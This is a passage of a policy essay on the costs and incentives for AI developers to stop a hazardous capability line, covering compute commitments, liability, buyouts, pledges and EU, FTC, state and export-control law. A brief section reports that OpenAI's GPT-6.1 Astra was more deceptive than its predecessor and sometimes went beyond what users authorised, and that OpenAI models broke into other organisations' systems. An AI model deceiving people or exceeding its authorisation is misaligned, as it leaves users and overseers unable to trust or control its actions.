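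The cost of a stop depends largely on the payments Anthropic could not avoid. Reuters, working from an earlier draft of the prospectus, reported computing commitments of at least $518 billion, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or would owe regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The agreements with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

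If half of Mint's total falls due by the end of 2030, Anthropic will have to pay more than $100 billion a year on average. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year. It has roughly $130 billion in cash and short-term investments to help cover the difference, but it still needs sales to grow quickly, and it warns in its prospectus that sales growth will slow over time.

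While demand exceeds the available compute, as it seemed to for much of 2026, a developer can drop a product line and sell the freed capacity to someone else. If growth slows while the developer still has to pay for that compute, every lost customer will be expensive. A regulator might therefore find it cheaper to ask for a stop during a boom, even though the developer is most ambitious then.

A developer can easily overuse these commitments as an argument. Developer A would lose $700 million of sales, which is about 1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A developer that cites hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts as a reason to keep one narrow line of business should have to show how much of that compute the line pays for.

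### Growth promised to investors

Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of defaulting on its financing. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that these companies' financial backers are betting on speed and will not let them slow down.

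This may overstate what shareholders can do. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Its seven founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they would have the votes to close a profitable line without other investors' consent.

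Investors can still sell their shares or decline to provide more money. Anthropic's value of $2 trillion on its first day of trading was about 30 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. If investors valued Developer A the same way and treated all its sales alike, losing $700 million of annual sales would take about $21 billion off its value. This estimate is crude, and a regulator should not add it to the formula's result, because a fall in the share price partly reflects future profits that the formula already counts. But it helps explain why executives and employees who own shares might fight hard over a line that costs only $200 million a year to give up.

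### Losing position in later markets

P is the most speculative part of the sum and the easiest for a developer to inflate. Suppose Developer A believes that its hazardous line will lead to a market worth $1 billion a year in profit, and that stopping would reduce its chance of winning that market by 20 percentage points. P is then $200 million, which doubles the net cost. Neither number comes from the developer's accounts, and a regulator has no obvious way to refute them.

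Recent experience suggests that technical leads in AI are short. PitchBook's analysts put the half-life of a lead on *benchmarks*, the standard tests of AI models, at six to 12 months. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it on some coding benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on a general index while costing less at launch, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). If leads disappear this quickly anyway, a developer that gives one up loses less than it may claim.

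However, customers may stay with a developer after its lead over rivals ends. The Indian Express reported that businesses that had been with Anthropic for a year were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. An estimate based only on what a departing customer pays today would leave out that growth, though it is very unlikely to continue at the same rate.

P could exceed every other item for one hazardous ability, automating AI research. A developer gains most from this ability by using it in its own laboratory. Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Mint. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is to have its models improve their successors, and the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails. OpenAI has sold this ability to the public since November, when GPT-6.2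 Astra became its first public model with a High rating for AI self-improvement, according to InfoCity. Even if direct sales were small, a developer that gave up the ability would expect to fall behind in everything else it sells. *Who Can Say No?* claims that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. That is much more plausible for automated AI research than for help with pathogens, which few paying customers need.

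### Three decisions at OpenAI

In three decisions in 2026, OpenAI appeared to drop products. No one has reported that any of these products was profitable, so the decisions are weak evidence about how a developer would treat a hazardous product line that is profitable.

In March, OpenAI put a sexually explicit chatbot on hold indefinitely. It wanted to do long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding on a product, AFP reported, citing the *Financial Times*. Some employees had asked whether the feature suited the company's mission, and investors had worried that the damage to its reputation would outweigh the commercial gain. OpenAI was also shedding side projects, and families were suing it over harm that they attributed to ChatGPT. No figure for the expected revenue is public. The feature had not gone on sale, so OpenAI had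 no existing customers to lose, and B was probably close to zero. OpenAI only postponed a planned product, and it did not announce that it would remove the model's ability to write such text.

OpenAI went further in the same week and decided to close Sora, its video generator. The app had alarmed people in Hollywood and elsewhere (AP, 2026), and critics worried about *deepfakes*, realistic fake footage of real people. But OpenAI gave commercial reasons for closing it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the company wanted to simplify its range of products. Particle's *OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown Unravels Disney Deal as Company Refocuses on AI Agents* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said scarce compute had to go to AI agents and business products. OpenAI was under pressure from competition with Anthropic and the need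 to reduce its losses.

Sora's sales are not public, but its costs seem to have been very large. *Forbes* estimated that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day making videos for users, which an executive called "completely unsustainable" (Semafor, *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app*, 2026). At that rate, a year of Sora would have cost about $5.5 billion. Industry sources told Field (*OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*, 2026) that the service had also fallen behind competing video models. OpenAI did give up a partnership in which Disney was to license its characters and take a $1 billion stake. But that stake was an investment rather than sales, and Bloomberg reported that the deal consisted entirely of stock warrants, with no cash licensing fee. Closing Sora therefore probably saved OpenAI money.

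Of the three decisions, this one came closest to ending a capability line. OpenAI closed the app, set a date for ending outside developers' access and dropped its plans for video generation in ChatGPT. However, a spokesperson told Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*) that the Sora research team would continue to work on simulating the world for robotics. OpenAI therefore kept the people and much of the know-how, and could presumably return to video if compute became cheaper.

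The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September is the only one of the three that OpenAI explained mainly by safety concerns. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without asking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The publicly reported objections came from OpenAI's own safety staff, but the company was also under heavy outside pressure. According to Mother Jones, its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from developing new products without outside approval of its safety standards.

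OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. No one has published the revenue at stake, but OpenAI had other models to sell. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market, and the company had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only the week before, as Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes. The older Astra was also better at staying within its instructions, so customers who wanted that could keep using it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks.

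OpenAI could address the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra without giving up any ability because the fault lay in how the model behaved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The new model cost 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra but still trailed Claude Fable 5.2 on the general index that Mynavi News cites. OpenAI had also paused training for its most capable systems during the autumn, so it is hard to say how far the cancellation itself set the company back. The replacement arrived about two to seven weeks after the planned October release and had OpenAI's highest rating for cyber risk.

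## Giving a developer reasons to stop

A developer that cares only about profit will drop a capability line voluntarily if the benefits of stopping exceed the net cost. Developer A's net cost is $200 million a year, so any offer worth more than that should persuade it. Its directors may accept less if they already dislike the line, and will want more if they doubt the benefits will last.

Any one of these changes would bring Developer A to the break-even point:

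| Inducement | Change worth $200 million a year |
|---|---|
| Liability | Expected liability on the line rises from $90 million to $290 million |
| Higher prices | Customers pay 5% more on $4 billion of other sales |
| New purchases | Buyers who prefer safer suppliers bring $400 million of new sales at a 50% margin |
| Cheaper capital | Lenders charge one percentage point less on $20 billion of debt |
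| Direct payment | Somebody pays it $200 million |

Smaller changes can add up. An extra $80 million of expected liability and $240 million of new sales would have the same effect.

The benefit has to depend on stopping. A tax credit for safety research gives Developer A no reason to stop if it can collect the credit and keep selling attack tools.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes the hazardous line less profitable. If Developer A faces a 3% chance each year of a $3 billion judgment, that chance would have to rise to almost 10% before stopping became more profitable than continuing. Larger judgments would also help, but only up to what the company can pay, so liability is weakest against the largest disasters. If Developer A has $5 billion, a 3% chance of losing all of it costs an expected $150 million a year, and raising the possible judgment to $50 billion adds nothing to that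 cost.

Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap. An insurer would charge for the risk every year, before any harm occurred, and might refuse to cover the hazardous capability at all. Without a legal duty to insure, a developer can carry on without adequate cover. Anthropic, for example, continued selling its products after telling investors that its insurance may not be adequate. Insurers also have very little data for setting prices. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies.

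Liability can end a specific practice when the victims and the damages are easy to identify. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books, and to destroy the copies. American copyright law sets damages for each work, and the authors could show which books Anthropic had taken. The judge had also ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so Anthropic could stop pirating books without giving up its business. A hospital whose records were stolen by hackers using an AI model would have a much weaker case against the developer, because it would have to find out which model the hackers used and show that the attack would have failed without it.

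The standard of liability matters too. Amodei wants companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as adding that liability alone cannot ensure safety, and agrees. Under a fault-based rule, a developer that screens its users carefully may owe nothing when a user gets past the screening and causes harm, so the rule encourages better screening more than it encourages stopping. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a firm that must pay for all the harm it causes, careful or not, also has a reason to do less of the activity. A regulator who hopes liability will lead developers to drop a capability should therefore prefer strict liability for that capability.

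### Customers who pay for safety

In theory, customers who know how dangerous a product is will pay less for it. Askell and colleagues explain that this works poorly for AI because few buyers can judge the safety of a complex model, and much of the harm falls on other people, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. A bank will notice if its chatbot gives customers bad advice, but it probably won't notice, or pay to prevent, the same model helping a stranger attack a hospital.

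*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the easier case, in which an unsafe model hurts the customer. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The model lowers the firms' costs, but its mistakes harm them. For example, an agency loses reputation if the chatbot gives a traveller wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider bears none of this harm directly. The participants act in sequence.

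1. The provider decides how much to invest in making the model safer.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do for its own purposes.
4. The firms compete for customers.

A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety data and k is the firm's own. The cost that remains however much anyone invests is a, and the penalty for an unsafe model is b. The exponent ρ, which lies between zero and one, reduces the value of the provider's data because that data fits the firm's task less well. The exponent β determines how quickly accidents fall as the data grows.

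The provider earns money from safety only through its fees, and bargaining gives it just part of what its customers gain. Suppose some safety work costs $10 million and saves ten customers $3 million each. If the provider can recover 30% of those savings in fees, it would receive $9 million, which is less than the work costs. It therefore doesn't do the work, although the group would have been $20 million better off. The customers would be willing to contribute more, but each negotiates alone.

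Competition has the opposite effect on the firms that buy the model. They generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each hopes to take business from the others. They also invest less in safety when the provider invests more. The provider invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the token, as OpenAI does when it sells Astra to software developers.

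In an extension with several providers, Tsoy finds that customers' ability to leave lowers fees but doesn't change investment in safety. A customer with a rival's offer can bargain the fee down, but the reduction doesn't depend on how safe the provider makes its model, so the provider gains exactly as much as before from each further improvement in safety. This result requires switching to be somewhat difficult, for example because a firm has built software around one model. If switching were effortless, providers would undercut each other until they earned nothing from their customers and left the market. Firms that use an open-weight model generally get less safety investment in total, because no provider invests on behalf of all of them.

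Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, since the provider passes the cost on. New liability makes each accident more expensive, which encourages investment in safety, but it also lowers profits, which discourages it. The first effect is larger if safety work can prevent most of the accidents. A very strict safety standard may drive the provider out of the market, which Tsoy counts as a drawback. But the regulator may want exit from a hazardous line, if the developer can leave that line without leaving the rest of its market.

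The model excludes catastrophic risks and covers investment in safety rather than decisions to drop a product, but its results are still discouraging for a voluntary stop. Developers may underinvest in safety even when accidents harm their own customers, so customers are unlikely to pay enough to protect strangers. Some customers also want the hazardous capability itself, and a buyer looking for an attack tool won't pay extra for an AI system that refuses to attack.

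The evidence on real customers is mixed. Amodei writes that customers and job candidates sometimes push other companies to copy a responsible practice, but he gives no figures. The users who complained about Fable 5's blocks may well value a model that makes few mistakes but resent one that refuses to help.

### Buyers with a purchasing policy

A large buyer can make stopping a condition of its contracts, which scattered customers can't do. To make up Developer A's loss, such buyers would have to bring it $400 million a year in new business, as much as the hazardous line sells. Paying higher prices for existing services would cost them less, because Developer A would keep the whole increase without having to provide anything extra.

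Governments are the obvious customers to press a developer to drop a capability, but the Pentagon used its contract to press Anthropic to allow more uses. A defence ministry may want the cyber abilities that another department wants to end, so a government would have to settle that disagreement before its purchasing policy could have a clear effect. Hospitals and water companies have more consistent interests because they are mainly potential victims of cyberattacks, but they buy less.

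Companies that supply a developer can also apply pressure. Card companies pressured Civitai, a site for sharing image models, by threatening its ability to take payments.

A purchasing preference may also just split the market, with careful buyers moving to the developer that stopped and everyone else moving to its rivals. The developer would still be rewarded for stopping, but its rivals would keep selling the hazardous capability to the least careful customers. To prevent this, a careful buyer could refuse to buy anything from a company that sells the capability, which would put the rivals' harmless sales at risk as well.

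### Staff and investors

Skilled researchers are expensive to replace, which gives them some power over what a company builds. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google responded by publicly pledging not to develop AI for weapons.

Anthropic came under similar pressure in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model. He did not adopt the ban, but proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop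 the next one, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day version. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no incident had triggered it, so it is hard to tell how much the critics contributed.

Staff lose much of their influence when they resign. The people who leave tend to be the most worried, so those who remain are more comfortable with the work. Departing staff may also take their skills to a rival. Threatening to leave is therefore more useful than leaving, at least while the company believes the threat. Recruits also have some influence, but thezvi worries that candidates may praise whichever practice they think will get them hired. This would give rival companies a false idea of what attracts talent.

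Investors might reward a developer for stopping if they think safety protects the business. In September, when Amodei first called for slower progress, the analyst Carolina Milanesi argued that public investors were being asked to pay for Anthropic's "safety credibility", according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares. If a reputation for safety had raised the share price by just 1%, it would have brought in about $800 million, enough to cover Developer A's net cost for four years.

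Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced the November delay, a gain of some $140 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. But this is weak evidence of how investors would react to a real stop. Rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may have attracted buyers. The six-week delay also left every existing product on sale, so investors could welcome it as a sign of good management and still object to losing a profitable line permanently.

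### Paying a developer to close the line

A government or a charitable fund could pay Developer A to stop, either every year or once. The price of a single payment would depend on how long the line would have stayed profitable. At a discount rate of 10%, $200 million a year is worth about $1.2 billion today if it lasts ten years and about $500 million if it lasts three. Technical leads in AI often last less than a year, so a buyer should doubt that the profits would have lasted ten.

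The buyer also doesn't know how much stopping would cost the developer. Governments have dealt with this problem in other industries by holding auctions. In 2020 Germany's Federal Network Agency invited owners of hard-coal power stations to name the payment they would accept for closing. It ranked the bids by cost per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided and paid each winner the amount it bid. An owner who overstated the payment it needed risked losing to a cheaper bid.

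The first auction closed 11 plants with a combined capacity of 4,788 megawatts for €317 million. The average price was about €66,000 per megawatt, against a ceiling of €165,000. One of the winners, Vattenfall's plant at Moorburg in Hamburg, had opened only in 2015. The owners knew that the ceiling would fall in later rounds, and that the government could eventually order the remaining plants to close without compensation. This threat probably helped keep the bids down.

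Buyouts have a longer record in fisheries, where governments buy boats or permits when there are too many boats for the available fish. In 2003 the United States spent about $46 million to retire 91 trawlers and their permits, roughly a third of the trawl permits in the Pacific groundfish fishery. The government lent most of the money, and the remaining boats agreed to repay it through a levy on their catch because each could expect a larger share of the fish. AI developers that took over a rival's customers would also gain from its exit, but it would be perverse to fund a closure by letting others expand the same hazardous business.

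An earlier American programme, which bought out 79 boats in New England for about $24 million in the 1990s, was less successful. The General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, reported in 2000 that about 60 boats with previously unused permits had since begun to catch the same fish.

Anyone designing payments for AI would meet three problems that these schemes have already run into.

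**A fund may pay for closures that would have happened anyway.** In Germany's second auction, the winning bids ranged from €59,000 per megawatt down to zero, so at least one owner was willing to close for nothing. Others may have been almost as willing and asked for money because it was available. Suppose a fund pays ten AI developers $200 million each, and three of them would have stopped regardless. The fund has spent $2 billion to cause seven closures, or about $286 million each. A fund that had paid OpenAI to close Sora would probably have paid for something OpenAI was going to do anyway.

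Paying companies to abandon hazardous work could encourage them to start it. Clark, Munro and Sumaila argue in *Subsidies, Buybacks, and Sustainable Fisheries* (2005) that fishing-boat owners who expect a buyback build more boats, because the expected payment makes each boat worth more. An AI company could likewise develop an attack tool in the hope of being paid to abandon it. The fund could limit payments to product lines that were on sale before it announced the scheme, but this only works if companies believe there will be no second scheme. Companies could also expand an existing line before the auction, so the fund should base payments on earlier sales.

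A seller can take the money and later return to the market. German law barred the winning plants from burning coal to sell electricity, but the government let Uniper's plant at Heyden, another winner in the first auction, return to the market in August 2022 because Russia had cut gas supplies. In fisheries, buying a boat achieves little if its owner can use the money to buy another, so well-designed schemes also retire the permit.

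Unlike fishing under a permit scheme, training a model that can find software flaws doesn't require a licence, and a company may rebuild the ability without meaning to. A fund should therefore pay in yearly instalments and stop paying if independent tests show that the ability has returned. It should also expect other companies to develop the ability. An auction works less well when only two or three developers have the ability, because they have little reason to fear being undercut.

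No government or fund appears to pay AI developers to close hazardous product lines. The nearest proposal in the economic literature is a subsidy for the developer's safety work, which Tsoy suggests a regulator could finance partly by taxing the companies that benefit. The subsidy would make the products safer, but the developer would keep selling them.

### What pledges are worth

A company's pledge costs the regulator nothing. The company may hope to attract the recruits, customers and investors described above, and it can start as soon as it makes the pledge. The cost of keeping the pledge comes later, often when a rival starts to sell what the company has given up.

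Google's pledge on weapons lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company deleted its list of applications it would not pursue, which also covered surveillance that violated international norms. Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that there was global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. Human Rights Watch objected that the reversal showed why voluntary principles can't replace enforceable law. Both the executives and Human Rights Watch could be right. If democracies do need Google's help, a government could say so through a public process, but Google changed the pledge on its own.

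Anthropic's reversal in February 2026 was more elaborate. Besides dropping its promise to pause, the company turned some of its obligations into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models. GovAI explains that Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It promised to publish an assessment of its overall risks every three to six months, and to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at similar cost. Two months before it had Mythos, Anthropic also removed references to cyber operations from the policy without giving a reason. Cyber operations had been under assessment but had never been a formal category.

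Anthropic's main argument was about rivals. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member defended the flexible approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

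This last argument applies to any pledge that depends on a developer's own tests, and it seems stronger to me than the argument about rivals.

 An outside tester would remove much of the problem.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, wrote that earlier versions had warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The first version, in 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the exception in the second version was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have pressed the American government to regulate.

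OpenAI's April 2025 policy has a similar clause, which allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Such clauses make a pledge easier to sign, because the developer knows it won't be held back while its rivals go ahead. They also let the least careful rival set the standard for everyone. If two developers have the same clause, each can cite the other as a reason to continue.

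Critics of Anthropic's change worried mainly about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, and so made later coordination between laboratories and governments harder. He does thank it for admitting the change openly. GovAI feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But it also thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

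The old pledge did lead eleven other companies to adopt similar frameworks, which then served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic also delayed its next model in November 2026, when no pledge appears to have required it. A developer's published commitments may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do, which could be less or more than it promised.

### Making a pledge harder to reverse

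Google and Anthropic each changed course without needing a competitor clause, because each could rewrite its own policy. All twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provide for updates. Anthropic's (2026) policy log lists eight versions up to May 2026, four of them issued since February 2026. The most useful terms therefore restrict who can change the pledge and how quickly.

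Someone outside management should have to approve any change to a developer's pledge. GovAI suggests requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain level of capability, and the same rule could apply to resuming a line of work the company has stopped. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public purpose, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic could also let the trust veto changes to a pledge. A shareholder vote would add little at Anthropic, because the founders control most of the votes.

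A notice period would help too. If Developer A had to give 12 months' notice before returning to the line, regulators would have time to respond, and customers and staff could object before sales began.

The pledge should name an action that outsiders can check. GovAI, for example, proposes minimum levels of staffing or investment for safety goals. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical screening at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It met the goal almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The target was specific and dated, but Anthropic judged the result itself, and meeting the target did not require it to give up any sales. A pledge to drop a capability needs an independent judge because the company would gain much more by judging itself leniently.

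If a developer insists on a competitor clause, which lets it lift the limit when a rival has the same ability, the clause should apply only after an independent tester has found that ability in a product sold by a named rival. A forecast that a rival will soon acquire it should not be enough, since someone in the company can always produce one. The developer should also have to restore the limit once the rival accepts the same limit.

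Finally, the developer could put up money. If Developer A expected to gain $200 million a year for three years by going back to the line, deterring it would take a deposit of more than about $500 million. An independent trustee could hold the deposit and return it with interest after three years if the tests stayed clean. A developer that meant to keep its word would lose little except the use of the money, so a refusal would be some evidence that it didn't mean to.

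## Requiring a developer to stop by law

If Developer A turns down every offer, a government can still order it to stop. The government doesn't have to cover the $200 million a year that stopping costs, but it needs legal authority over the particular capability and a penalty large enough to make disobeying unprofitable. Few of the available laws were written with hazardous AI capabilities in mind, so they vary considerably in what they cover.

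| Instrument | What triggers it | Whom it binds | How narrowly it cuts | Can the firm go on trading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on a practice | Selling or using AI for a listed practice | Every supplier and user in the EU | One use | Yes |
| Withdrawal or recall by the European Commission | A breach of the duties on general-purpose models, or a serious systemic risk | One developer, for its EU sales | One model, or some access to it | Yes, with other models and outside the EU |
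| US Federal Trade Commission order | Deceptive or unfair conduct | One company, often by settlement | A dataset, a model or a use | Yes |
| State ban | Whatever the statute forbids | Anyone doing business in the state | Usually one use | Yes |
| Injunction | A lawsuit and proof of harm | The parties to the case | As the judge decides | Usually |
| Export control letter | Officials' judgment that exports are too risky | One company | Named products, by the customer's nationality or location | Yes, with other products |

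None of these legal options is well suited to ending research. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, so Developer A could keep its attack team working in Europe as long as it sold nothing there.

### European bans and recalls

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned a short list of practices. They include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The bans apply to every company, so a developer that complies does not lose the business to a law-abiding competitor in the same market. The bans are also narrow, so a company that may not sell emotion recognition for monitoring office staff may still be able to sell the same software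 for market research.

From 2 December 2026, the list also covers AI-generated intimate imagery of people who have not consented, and child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament's negotiating position of March 2026 exempted systems with effective safeguards against making such intimate images. If regulators apply the final ban in the same way, specialised "nudifier" apps will have to close, while general image generators can stay on sale with better screening. The ban would then end one type of product, but the underlying models would still be able to make the images.

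The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose Developer A sells $4.4 billion a year, with $400 million from the hazardous line and $4 billion from everything else. Its maximum fine would be $308 million. If it thought the chance of paying that fine in a given year was below 65%, it would expect to make more money by ignoring the ban.

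The Commission's power over general-purpose models is broader. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's duties on their developers, and it can require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before doing so, it can open a dialogue with the developer and make the developer's proposals binding. The Commission must normally state its exact grounds and give the developer at least ten working days to reply. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the developer and review the decision promptly.

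The Commission does not appear to have ordered a recall yet. The maximum fine for refusing one is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Developer A, 3% would be $132 million, less than one year's net cost of stopping. Enforcing a recall would therefore depend on repeated fines, or on the developer's reluctance to defy a regulator that oversees the rest of its European business.

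### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

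This is a severe remedy, because a company loses the product as well as the data. But it did not end the company's work on face recognition. The company had already closed the app and was selling face recognition to businesses under the name Paravision. It said its newest model used no Ever users' data. If the FTC objects only to how a company obtained its data, the company can usually rebuild the same capability with lawful data.

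In 2023, the FTC prohibited Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using face recognition for surveillance for five years after its cameras had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The order stopped the hazardous activity while letting Rite Aid continue running pharmacies. But it bound only one customer of the technology, so the companies that made such systems could keep selling them to other shops.

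A developer that openly sells attack tools to anyone who pays may not be deceiving its customers. The FTC would then have to show that the sales were unfair, meaning that they caused substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the benefits. That is hard to prove for a tool that defenders also use.

The agency's priorities can also change. In 2024 it prohibited Rytr, a small company with an AI writing tool, from selling a service that generates customer reviews. It set that order aside in December 2025, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. By October 2026 it was investigating AI companies across the industry, including Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. An investigation could lead to new orders, but a regulator planning a permanent stop cannot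 assume the FTC will keep enforcing it.

### State laws and injunctions

American states have passed both bans and disclosure laws. Since January 2026, Texas has prohibited companies from developing or distributing AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material. Because the ban depends on the developer's intent, it doesn't cover general-purpose models, which are made for many other purposes. It would also rarely apply to a developer whose coding assistant is also good at breaking into computers.

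California's law on the most advanced models, in force since the same month, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state shut down a capability. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version of the law that takes effect in January 2027 is much closer to California's. State laws are also uncertain because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge those that conflict with federal AI policy.

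A court injunction can be more specific than a statute. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of several nudifier websites in 2024, and one settlement included a permanent injunction against operating such sites. The case was simple because the sites did little besides nudify images. Florida's attorney general wants a far broader injunction against OpenAI, one that would bar new products. A judge has to weigh the harm an injunction would prevent against the harm it would do, and it would be hard to justify stopping all development at a company with many lawful products.

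Injunctions take time to win and bind only the parties to the case. Their main advantage is that both sides can present evidence to a judge who is independent of both.

### Export controls

Export law can work within hours. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for particular exports without public consultation. The department has previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

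The department first used this power to limit access to a commercial AI model in June 2026, when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule on products that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these grounds had never been used to restrict access for every foreigner in every country.

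Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The customer sends a question and receives an answer, but the model stays on the developer's servers. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

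The government could argue that giving customers access to a model is much like handing over the technology, because they can copy much of its ability by training another model on its answers. In response, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares AI models to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying should make access to an AI model one.

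Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have decided whether they were lawful. Even if they were, export control is a poor way to end a hazardous capability because it restricts access by nationality, so an American criminal could keep using a model that a Canadian hospital had to give up.

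### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

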